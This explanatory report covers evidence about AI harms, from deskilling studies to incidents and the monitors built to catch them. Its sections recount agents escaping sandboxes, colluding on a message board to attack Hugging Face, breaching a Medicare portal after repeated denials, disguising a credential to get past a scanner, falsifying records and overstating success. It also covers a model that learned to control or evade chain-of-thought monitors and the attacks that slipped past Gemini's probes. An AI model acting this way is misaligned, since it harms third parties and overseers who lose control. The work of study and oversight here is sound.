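Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the system become less attentive without it, which is plausible, but other changes could also explain the fall. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, below the earlier rate without it. Randomised trials have generally found that these detectors help doctors find more adenomas, so the patients or working conditions had probably changed too. The study justifies further investigation but doesn't prove that AI made these doctors less skilled.

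Hamsa Bastani and colleagues provide stronger evidence about cause from a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a school in Turkey. Pupils who practised mathematics with a chatbot based on GPT-4 solved 48% more of the practice problems than pupils without one, but scored 17% lower than them in an exam taken without the chatbot. A second version, which gave teacher-written hints instead of full answers, helped even more with practice and caused no significant loss in the exam. The pupils were learning the subject for the first time, so the experiment shows that a chatbot can stop people from acquiring a skill, but it didn't test whether a chatbot erodes a skill they already have.

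Under other conditions, people seem to learn from the tool. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support workers as their company introduced a language-model assistant that suggested replies. Workers with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour, and the least experienced gained the most. When the assistant broke down, workers who had been using it still handled problems faster than they had before its introduction. This is nearly the same comparison as in the colonoscopy study, with the opposite result, although the company did not introduce the assistant at random. One possible reason for the difference is that the assistant showed workers how their best colleagues answered customers, whereas the detector only showed doctors where to look.

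## Agents acting on real systems, and hostile users

The customer-service assistant only suggested replies, and a worker decided whether to send them, but an AI agent carries out its own decisions. It can take hundreds of actions, such as changing files, sending messages and logging in to other computers, before anyone checks the result, and some of these actions are hard to undo. Three incidents that became known in 2026 show how this can go wrong, although all three involved OpenAI's staff or its own training and tests, not the public.

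### Small errors over a long task

An agent's actions can change the problems it faces later, whereas a written test gives every model the same questions. If an agent renames a file at step 40, for example, a program may fail at step 90 as a result. An agent with three reasonable options at each of 20 steps could follow about 3.5 billion different paths, and a tester who runs the task 1,000 times will see very few of them. Simulated tools let testers run more tasks, but the simulator may not respond as the real system would.

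An agent also often works with permissions set up for another purpose. An employee's account may allow her to delete a shared database, though she knows never to do so. An agent using her account may not know this informal rule, and the software would allow the deletion. Other agents can make the outcome even less predictable, because they react to what the first one does.

An agent that rarely makes mistakes can still fail often on long tasks. If each action independently has a probability p of a serious mistake, the chance of completing n actions without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for test requests. At one serious mistake per 1,000 actions, an agent has a 98% chance of completing a 20-action task without one, but only a 61% chance for a 500-action task. A developer who tested only short tasks would have little warning that nearly four in ten of the long ones go wrong. To have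 a 99% chance on the 500-action task, the agent would need an error rate of about one in 50,000 actions.

In practice, mistakes are not independent. An agent that notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes would complete about 95% of the long tasks. But one mistake can cause others, as when Laban and Hayashi's models kept relying on a wrong first answer, and an agent cannot take back an email it has already sent.

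Persistence helps an agent finish its work and also get past restrictions. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an agent that makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of getting through. A restriction that held when the developer tested a model that stopped after a few attempts may fail with a more persistent one.

### A persistent model in internal use

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had temporarily withdrawn staff access to a long-running model that had already disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. The existing tests had missed its failures and were less suited to such long tasks.

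OpenAI's clearest example comes from an internal evaluation. The task, taken from a public contest, was to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, an isolated computer meant to prevent it from affecting outside systems, then published its results. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

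The harm was slight, but OpenAI couldn't fully undo it. Although the company quickly withdrew the submission, other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries credited it. One of those entries came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest.

OpenAI says it found the problems by monitoring internal use of the model, but gives no dates. It also found that the model became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, which would raise its error rate as a task went on. Training the model to remember instructions helped.

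Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed some of the sessions that had gone wrong, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One of the missed actions was a command to stop every process on the machine that the agent had permission to stop, which did no damage only because it timed out. If OpenAI rated the command as low severity because it did no damage, the rating understates the risk.

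### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which a model must exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. It asked two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with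 its cybersecurity filters switched off.

Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon found a way to produce the right answers, but believed an automated scorer would reject answers obtained improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack gained them nothing.

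The group achieved things that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. Agents divided the work, and one of them sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances on the test so that others could learn from the result. Sharing also makes rare discoveries much more important. If one agent in 10,000 would find a certain weakness, a test of a single agent will almost certainly miss it. Among 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one finds it is about 86%, and once that agent posts it, all the others can use it.

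Messages from other agents could also weaken an agent's restraint. One agent recognised that it had no permission to harm a real company and paused. Another then posted an order to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated this as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was spreading, more than 90% quickly joined.

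OpenAI thinks this behaviour came from training. It teaches models to cooperate through an official tool, and in rare cases they began to cooperate without it. An agent made the first known request on a message board on 12 May, when it needed a missing file during a training run. OpenAI had tested the sandbox. It monitored the models' reasoning in many training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in the July evaluations. Afterwards, it created a test of how readily a model compromises outside systems during ExploitGym.

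OpenAI's technical report shows that people had several earlier chances to stop the agents:

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and forbidden internet access | Leaders who handled the July alert did not grasp the board's significance |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym and a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
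| 4–5 July | A shared service failed, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | Took the service offline, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack | Asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to the agents, then to the link with Hugging Face | Stopped the test and disclosed its role on 21 July |

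The tools raised alerts and staff found the cause of at least two, so better detection alone might not have been enough. OpenAI now has clearer rules about who must respond to an alert and who can stop a run. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI set the dates covered by the outside inquiry, which excluded the events in May and a later attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, though that model had taken part in the attack, and they can't rule out that it misled them. At least 96 transcripts also contained records that agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments. OpenAI reports that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected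 the logs its graders and monitors see. The two findings are compatible only if those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators read. The number of messages is better established than the agents' motives, because it comes from a copy of the board itself.

OpenAI's agents formed another such group on a German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by agents on the wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Fortune (2026) reports that when moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent directed the others to a backup page. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. The researchers could reconstruct it because the wiki was public and its edit history survived.

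### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to parliament, reports that the agent had been asked to research medical spending. It first tried to obtain non-public data from another health agency and failed. It then read parts of internal program files on the Medicare portal and created a small test file on the server.

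OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) quotes the defence minister as saying that the portal held only aggregated data. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal had repeatedly denied the agent access and that the agent had found a way around the denials.

The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public product. Accounts differ on whether it was being trained or tested. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* calls the incident a training exercise in one place and an evaluation in another. The OpenAI statements quoted in the press mention no earlier test of how the agent would behave when a website refused it access.

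Nobody noticed the intrusion at the time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed the Australian agency responsible on 10 September, at an address meant for tips from the public, and staff first saw the message about 36 hours later. The government announced the breach on 24 September. Its own systems had not detected the agent, so Australia would probably not have learned of the breach if OpenAI hadn't reviewed those runs.

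### How much the test conditions explain

These incidents may reveal more about badly arranged tests than about the risks of deployment. OpenAI similarly said that the conditions "did not reflect ordinary deployment" in several other cases, in which its models reached the public internet during cybersecurity tests run by outside organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute ran some of these tests and had not told the models to stay off the internet. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that the institute's researchers were unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real, so evaluation awareness may have affected what it did.

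The argument has some merit for the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, set tasks that may have had no solution, and let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. Agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from its coding product made models less than one-hundredth as likely to compromise outside systems. The company also estimates that its current monitors of reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Both results come from OpenAI's own work after the incident, when it knew what to look for. Even with a hundredfold reduction in the rate, a product that runs 100 times as many agents could compromise about as many systems.

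But some of the faults were ordinary. On 8 May, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked files it couldn't open, and it tried to get around its internet restrictions. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task, and broken links are common. The Medicare agent was looking up health spending, not taking a hacking test, and the Hugging Face passwords that agents used were already exposed on the public internet. The long-running model also misbehaved in internal deployment. The three incidents are poor evidence of how often a public product will do such things, but good evidence that an agent may exceed its permissions when it meets an everyday obstacle.

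### People who adapt to safeguards

Once a system is public, some people will try to use it for harm. Like a persistent agent, they can keep trying and need to get past a safeguard only once. They also learn from each refusal, so their chance of success may rise instead of staying at 1%. A fixed set of test attacks can't show how well a safeguard will hold up against people who have studied it.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it investigated, closed the accounts it identified and notified the organisations affected. It estimated that Claude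 had done 80–90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion.

Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work, but the operators misled it about who they were and what the work was for. Companies pay security firms to look for weaknesses in their systems, and those firms make many of the same requests. A model that sees only part of the work can't reliably tell attackers from security firms, and refusing all such requests would hinder the firms too. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. The operators therefore had to check its results, which gave the targets some protection.

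Security researchers criticised Anthropic for not publishing technical traces of the attack, which other organisations could have used to search their own systems for signs of it or to check Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont said that the attackers had invented nothing new. Dan Tentler doubted that the attackers could get such obedient and competent work from a model that often refused or misled everyone else. Anthropic also corrected its description of the attack's speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The company had a commercial interest in the story because it made Claude look capable and Anthropic look vigilant.

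These criticisms weaken the 80–90% figure more than the claim that the campaign took place. Anthropic did not explain how it weighed thousands of routine actions against a few human decisions, and choosing the target may matter more than any number of automated steps. Doubts about whether a model could do this kind of work at all now look weaker. In July 2026, the agents that attacked Hugging Face went from controlling one machine to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, with nobody directing them. Those agents ran on newer models, so the attack doesn't confirm what Claude did in 2025.

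Anthropic said it had improved its detection after the campaign. But a group that loses its accounts can open new ones or run an open model on its own computers, where the developer cannot see the requests or cut off access. A fall in the number of attacks Anthropic detects could therefore mean that attackers have given up, learned to avoid detection or moved elsewhere.

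## Monitors that read activations and reasoning during use

A company that runs a model on its own servers can record the model's activations and chain of thought and check them during a conversation. Nobody can explain most of what the activations mean, but a monitor only has to separate harmful cases from harmless ones, which doesn't require a full explanation.

### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google now uses probes based on this work in the public versions of Gemini.

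Google also trains Gemini to refuse such requests, but attackers can often get round the training. A second language model could check every request, though one as capable as Gemini might double the cost. A probe is far cheaper because Gemini has already computed the activations that it reads. The simplest kind calculates a score for each token and takes the average:

f = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

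Here n is the number of tokens in the request, and each x is the list of activations for one token at a chosen layer, about halfway through the network. The probe has a list of weights, w, of the same length, and the product w·x multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts w until harmful requests tend to score high and harmless ones low, and the probe then flags any request that scores above a threshold. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder without labels and interpret its features afterwards, but they train a probe on examples that people have labelled. Google's team used 3,175 labelled examples.

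### Averages, maxima and long texts

Gemini accepts about a million tokens at once, enough for several collections of computer code. Suppose every token of a 200-token harmful request scores 5 and every harmless token scores −1. On its own, the request averages 5. Inside 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the average is

(200 × 5 − 899,800 × 1) / 900,000 ≈ −0.999

which is almost exactly what the code would score without the request. The highest score in the text is still 5, however much code surrounds it.

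The averaging probe missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones. A more elaborate version, which learns to give some tokens more weight in the average, still missed 87.9% of the long ones. The team therefore built a probe called MultiMax, which passes the activations through a small network to get a new list, y, for each token. It then scores every token with several sets of weights, v₁ to v_H, and adds up the highest score from each set:

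f = max(v₁·y) + max(v₂·y) + … + max(v_H·y)

One version of the monitor missed 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 7.8% of long harmless requests. Another version flagged 82% of them. When a monitor uses the maximum score across all tokens, any single token can cause a false alarm. If one harmless token in ten million scores high enough to do so, a request of 1,000 tokens has a 0.01% chance of a false alarm, while one of 900,000 tokens has a chance of about 8.6%.

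The design the team selected for further tests is a compromise that takes a weighted average over each run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest of these averages, so one stray token is usually not enough to trigger it. It missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless requests, although the team had trained it only on short texts. Training an older design on long texts gave a similar overall error but took 22 times the resources.

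### Attacks that the probes still missed

The table compares the simple averaging probe, the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to classify the same requests.

| Test set | Error | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | False alarms | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarms | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
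| Short attacks | Missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | Missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several messages | Missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | Missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Adaptive attacks | Missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe did well on long texts and known jailbreaks, which are published tricks for getting past safeguards. It did much worse on conversations that begin innocently and become malicious over several messages. Only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were attacks of this kind, so adding more such examples might help.

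Gemini 2.5 Pro created the adaptive attacks by rewriting each harmful request as part of a story, and the team checked that the new version still drew a harmful answer. The selected probe missed more than two in five of these attacks. Some other probes caught far more but also flagged many harmless requests. One missed only 3.9% of the adaptive attacks but flagged 44% of long harmless requests. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

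They describe their best probes as comparable to language models, and the results support this. They also claim that a version of the selected probe outperformed every language model, but they report an overall error of 2.5% for it, against 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All these figures come from test sets the team put together, so they don't show how often the probes in the public product are right.

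### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

The team got better results by combining a probe with a language model in a cascade, which has two thresholds:

- If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the system lets the request through.
- If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the system treats the request as an attack.
- If the score is in between, a language model decides.

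If r is the share of requests in between, the average cost of checking a request is

cost = cost of the probe + r × cost of the language model

Nearly all of the cascade's cost depends on the share of requests passed to the language model, because the probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run. When the cascade passed 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, it had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. If those requests are of typical length, this costs about a twelfth as much as having Flash check every request. Another cascade, which cost about a fiftieth as much as checking every request with Flash, also had a lower error than Flash alone. Passing on more requests eventually made the results worse, because the probe was right about some cases that Flash got wrong.

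The saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy, where the margins of error mostly overlap. A cascade also can't correct the probe's confident mistakes. If a disguised attack scores below the lower threshold, the cascade never passes it to the language model.

### Why most alarms about rare behaviour are false

Suppose that a behaviour occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. A monitor detects 99% of these cases, which is its sensitivity, and wrongly flags 1% of all other conversations, which is its false-alarm rate. Among a million conversations, 100 contain the behaviour and the monitor flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 that don't. The share of its alarms that are right is therefore

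99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.98%

In general, for a prevalence p, sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f,

share of alarms that are right = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Raising the sensitivity to 100% would barely help, since only 0.99% of alarms would then be correct. To make half of the alarms correct, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 1 in 10,000. For this reason, the Google team counted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack when it chose its thresholds.

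Whether such a monitor is useful depends on what the company does with the alarms. If the company blocked every flagged conversation, it would cut off about 101 innocent users for each guilty one. But a flagged conversation is about 98 times as likely as an average one to contain the behaviour, so it makes sense to check those conversations more carefully. If a second monitor with the same error rates checked them, and its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's, about half of the conversations it flagged would contain the behaviour. Their mistakes usually aren't independent, though. For example, a probe and a language model may both wrongly flag a student who asks how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax.

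Anthropic ran a two-stage search of this kind in 2026, after its models reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests meant to be sealed off. The first stage scanned 481 million transcripts (The Next Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*) for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million, or about 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic says the search found the four incidents it already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity. This is useful but modest evidence that there were no others, because a search that catches only half of such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four. The known incidents may also have been easier to find than any that remained.

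Sensitivity is hard to measure in real use because a developer sees the alarms but not the misses. In the example with a million conversations, the monitor misses one case, so reviewers would have to read about 3 million unflagged conversations to have a 95% chance of finding a miss. Developers therefore test monitors on cases they already have. According to Business Standard, OpenAI published tests of its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents in October 2026. The recorded incidents were ones that somebody had already noticed.

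Even a very sensitive monitor can't detect problems in conversations that never reach it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use switched off both the filters and the logging of flagged messages for about 50,000 contractors. Anthropic later had to go back to the raw transcripts. OpenAI likewise did not monitor reasoning in the evaluations that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

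METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which catalogues cases from before that attack, includes 25 in which an agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. METR found no case where an agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, and concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all the cases if the companies had applied it. But a case in which an agent erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear in a catalogue.

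### What an agent's reasoning reveals

A language model can also monitor another model by reading its chain of thought. This is most useful when the model's actions alone are ambiguous. For example, if an agent does badly on a research task, its actions may not show whether it lacked the ability or failed on purpose.

In July 2026, OpenAI described a case involving the long-running model to which it had earlier suspended staff access. The model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a security scanner blocked it because it had included a credential. The model then disguised the credential and wrote, in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was doing this to get round the scanner. Each step might have looked harmless to a monitor that checked one action at a time.

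OpenAI responded with a monitor that reads the whole session. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent may continue. In its July account, the company said it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since it began restoring access several weeks earlier. It had made the first version of the monitor deliberately cautious and was still trying to reduce needless interruptions.

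To estimate how often a newer model would misbehave in such work, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor read the chains of thought and rated any misconduct from 0 to 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these results:

| Severity | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2, such as overstating success | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |
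| 3, conduct a user would strongly object to | 73 flags (0.135%) | 34 flags (0.063%) |
| 4, part of a broader misaligned plan | None | None |

In one task flagged at level 3, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. Level 4 alarms illustrate the base-rate problem, because so far every one has been either false or part of a test of the monitor.

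Chance is unlikely to explain the fall from 73 flags to 34. But OpenAI's other tests show that Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of misconduct than Sol's, so the monitor may miss more of Astra's misconduct. If it caught all of Sol's serious misconduct but only 47% of Astra's, the true rates would be equal. OpenAI reports no such difference for these tasks, and other tests suggest that Astra respects restrictions better. Some of the improvement is therefore probably real, but we can't tell how much from the flags alone.

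### Whether the reasoning reflects the computation

Reading a chain of thought reliably shows why a model acted only if the text contains the reasoning that led to the action. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues helped write a mid-2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

One way to check a model's reasoning text is to change something in a task, such as adding a hint, and see whether the model's answers change. A monitor then reads the reasoning and judges whether the hint had any influence. In one of OpenAI's tests, researchers added a patient's opinion to health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for them, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed the influence. In the same test, Astra's final answers acknowledged the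 opinion more often than Sol's did, so the answer was sometimes more informative than the reasoning.

In every test in this series, monitors given the chain of thought did substantially better than those given only actions and answers. Longer reasoning usually made models easier to monitor. The chain of thought is therefore useful evidence about what a model is doing, though it isn't a complete record of the computation.

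In another series of tests, researchers asked models to control how they wrote their reasoning, for example by using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 complied in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. In one test, researchers gave Astra a trivia question and told it to think about something else. It filled its reasoning with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk, then answered correctly. Recalling a fact takes little reasoning, so this doesn't show that Astra could solve a hard problem the same way. OpenAI found no sign that the model could hide reasoning it needed for a task inside unrelated text.

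### Astra becomes harder to monitor

On 3 September 2026, the day it released Astra, OpenAI acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra controls its chain of thought better and is less likely to write down incriminating information. When researchers instructed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stressed that its concerns came largely from adversarial tests like these, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules.

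OpenAI also found a decline in monitorability in its standard tests, where that caveat does not apply because nobody encouraged the model to hide anything. Most of the decline came from Astra's shorter chains of thought, which were more often empty or nearly empty. When the researchers compared chains of similar length, much of the difference disappeared, particularly among the longer ones, but Astra remained harder to monitor in two of the tests. Astra can also do considerably more than earlier models without writing any reasoning, and on those tasks a monitor can check only its actions.

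OpenAI has not established the cause. It is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning text when grading the model in training, and it thinks that changes to the model's architecture do not explain the increased control. Outside experts still worried about the architecture. It is a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it writes a token. Fortune (2026) reports that they were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the design until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

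For now, OpenAI monitors all public use of Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant computing power. It says it will not accept a further decline beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good conduct carries over to new situations. As one alternative, it is studying how to monitor activations, which exist even when a model writes nothing.

### Known behaviour, explanations and discoveries

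Activation monitors would still need someone to decide what to look for. Google trained its probes on examples of cyberattack requests, so they can detect similar requests, but there is no reason to expect them to detect kinds of harm missing from the examples. They also monitor only what users send to Gemini, so they can detect a dangerous request but not whether the model will comply.

A successful probe shows that Gemini's activations contain information that separates attacks from other requests. It does not explain the model, because Gemini may not use that information to produce its answers. Barez and colleagues warn researchers against concluding too much from the mere presence of information in a network.

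Chains of thought come closer to an explanation because they often give a reason, but the reason may be wrong. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, the model Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't. Readers can't tell from the text alone whether this belief led to the model's actions or was an excuse for them. The Next Web reports that Anthropic also used interpretability tools to work out what had happened. By then, the company knew which transcripts to examine.

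A developer needs a more general signal to find problems that nobody has described yet. OpenAI has language models search past ChatGPT conversations, from users who allow this use of their data, for points where the user's mood worsens. The models then consider whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, and group similar cases together. OpenAI found that these conversations were roughly twice as likely as others to contain breaches of its rules for its models. Worsening mood is a weaker signal than one from a monitor built for a known behaviour, but it can lead to problems that nobody was looking for. It would probably miss misconduct that people enjoy, such as GPT-4o's flattery.

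## What usage records and incident reports show

A monitor covers one company's traffic and mostly finds what its designers built it to detect. To learn how often AI systems harm people more generally, researchers need two numbers:

rate of harm = number of harmful cases ÷ number of uses

Few sources record both how many people use an AI system and what happens as a result. Companies can count conversations but seldom learn what users did next. Journalists and regulators hear about harm but usually don't know how many people used the same system without trouble.

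| Source | What it can count | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A company's usage records | Conversations, and how many contain a given request or reply | What happened after the conversation |
| Public incident databases | Harms that reached the press | The amount of use, and harms nobody reported |
| Reports to a regulator | Harms that fit a legal definition | Harms the company missed or thought too minor |
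| Field studies | Outcomes for people with and without a system | Most systems and most places |

### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic studies how people use Claude with a tool called Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it finds patterns in large numbers of conversations without staff having to read them:

1. Anthropic draws a random sample of conversations.
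2. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, answers a set question about each one, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other identifying details.
3. Another program turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm called k-means sorts the lists into groups.
4. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
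5. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads 50 summaries from each group and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a title and a short description.
6. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description contains private information.
7. Claude arranges the remaining groups into broader categories for analysts to browse.

In the third step, k-means looks for k centres that make this total as small as it can:

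total = sum over all summaries of ‖x − c‖²

Here x is the list of numbers for one summary and c is the centre of its group. The algorithm assigns each summary to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It must put every summary in a group, even one that resembles nothing else in the sample, so a single alarming conversation tends to be hidden in a larger group about something else. Anthropic keeps k, the number of groups, secret because someone running many accounts could use it to work out how much activity would go unnoticed.

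Anthropic's usage records show what share of conversations with Claude involve a given task. In a million conversations from October 2024, more than 10% were about developing websites and mobile apps. These shares depend partly on how Anthropic draws the sample. For some analyses, it picks conversations at random. For others, it picks Claude's replies at random and then includes the conversations they came from, so a conversation with 40 replies is about 20 times as likely to be included as one with two. A problem that grows during long conversations would look more common in a sample based on replies.

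### How accurate and how private Clio is

To test the whole process, the team had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known subjects. Clio put 94% under the right subject, compared with 5% for guessing. It got 84% right on a second set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, where a company most needs accurate counts. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that these conversations were poorer test material because Claude tends to avoid writing such content. Both tests were probably easier than real use, because Claude wrote each conversation to fit one subject, while real conversations can move between several.

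The team also checked 200 real conversations by hand, half of which Anthropic's filters had flagged as possibly harmful. The summaries were accurate for 96% of them. Most of the errors were in long conversations that covered several topics, some of which the summary left out. About 3% of the conversations in a typical group did not clearly belong there.

To test privacy, the team followed 5,000 conversations through Clio's process. About 10% of the originals contained details that could identify a person or a small organisation. This fell to about 1.5% after the first summary, and none of the final descriptions contained such details. But if each group held about 100 conversations, as the team assumes when estimating Clio's costs, there were only about 50 descriptions to check. By the rule of three, finding no failures among 50 is consistent with a true rate of up to 6%, though the final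 check would remove some of those failures. A deliberate attack is a harder test than ordinary conversations, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how someone might extract private information from this kind of analysis.

### What Clio has found and what it misses

Clio is good at finding activity that looks harmless until someone sees how much of it there is. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam, and Anthropic removed the accounts. For investigations like this, Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

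The company has also used Clio to look for mistakes in its safety filters. Claude rated how worrying each of 500,000 conversations was, and the team compared the average rating for each group of conversations with the share that the filters had flagged. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the filters often flagged conversations in which people wanted help with a CV or discussed the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They flagged only 31% of conversations in a group devoted to unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. The comparison treats Claude's ratings as correct, so it would not reveal any error that Claude and the filters share.

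Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, even when it is very dangerous. If Clio kept only groups of at least 50 conversations, it would discard a behaviour that appeared in 49 of a million sampled conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day could have almost 5,000 such cases daily.

Clio also has no information about what happened outside the chat. It can count requests for medical advice, but it can't determine how many people followed the advice or whether they recovered. Sharma and colleagues' study of disempowerment had the same limit.

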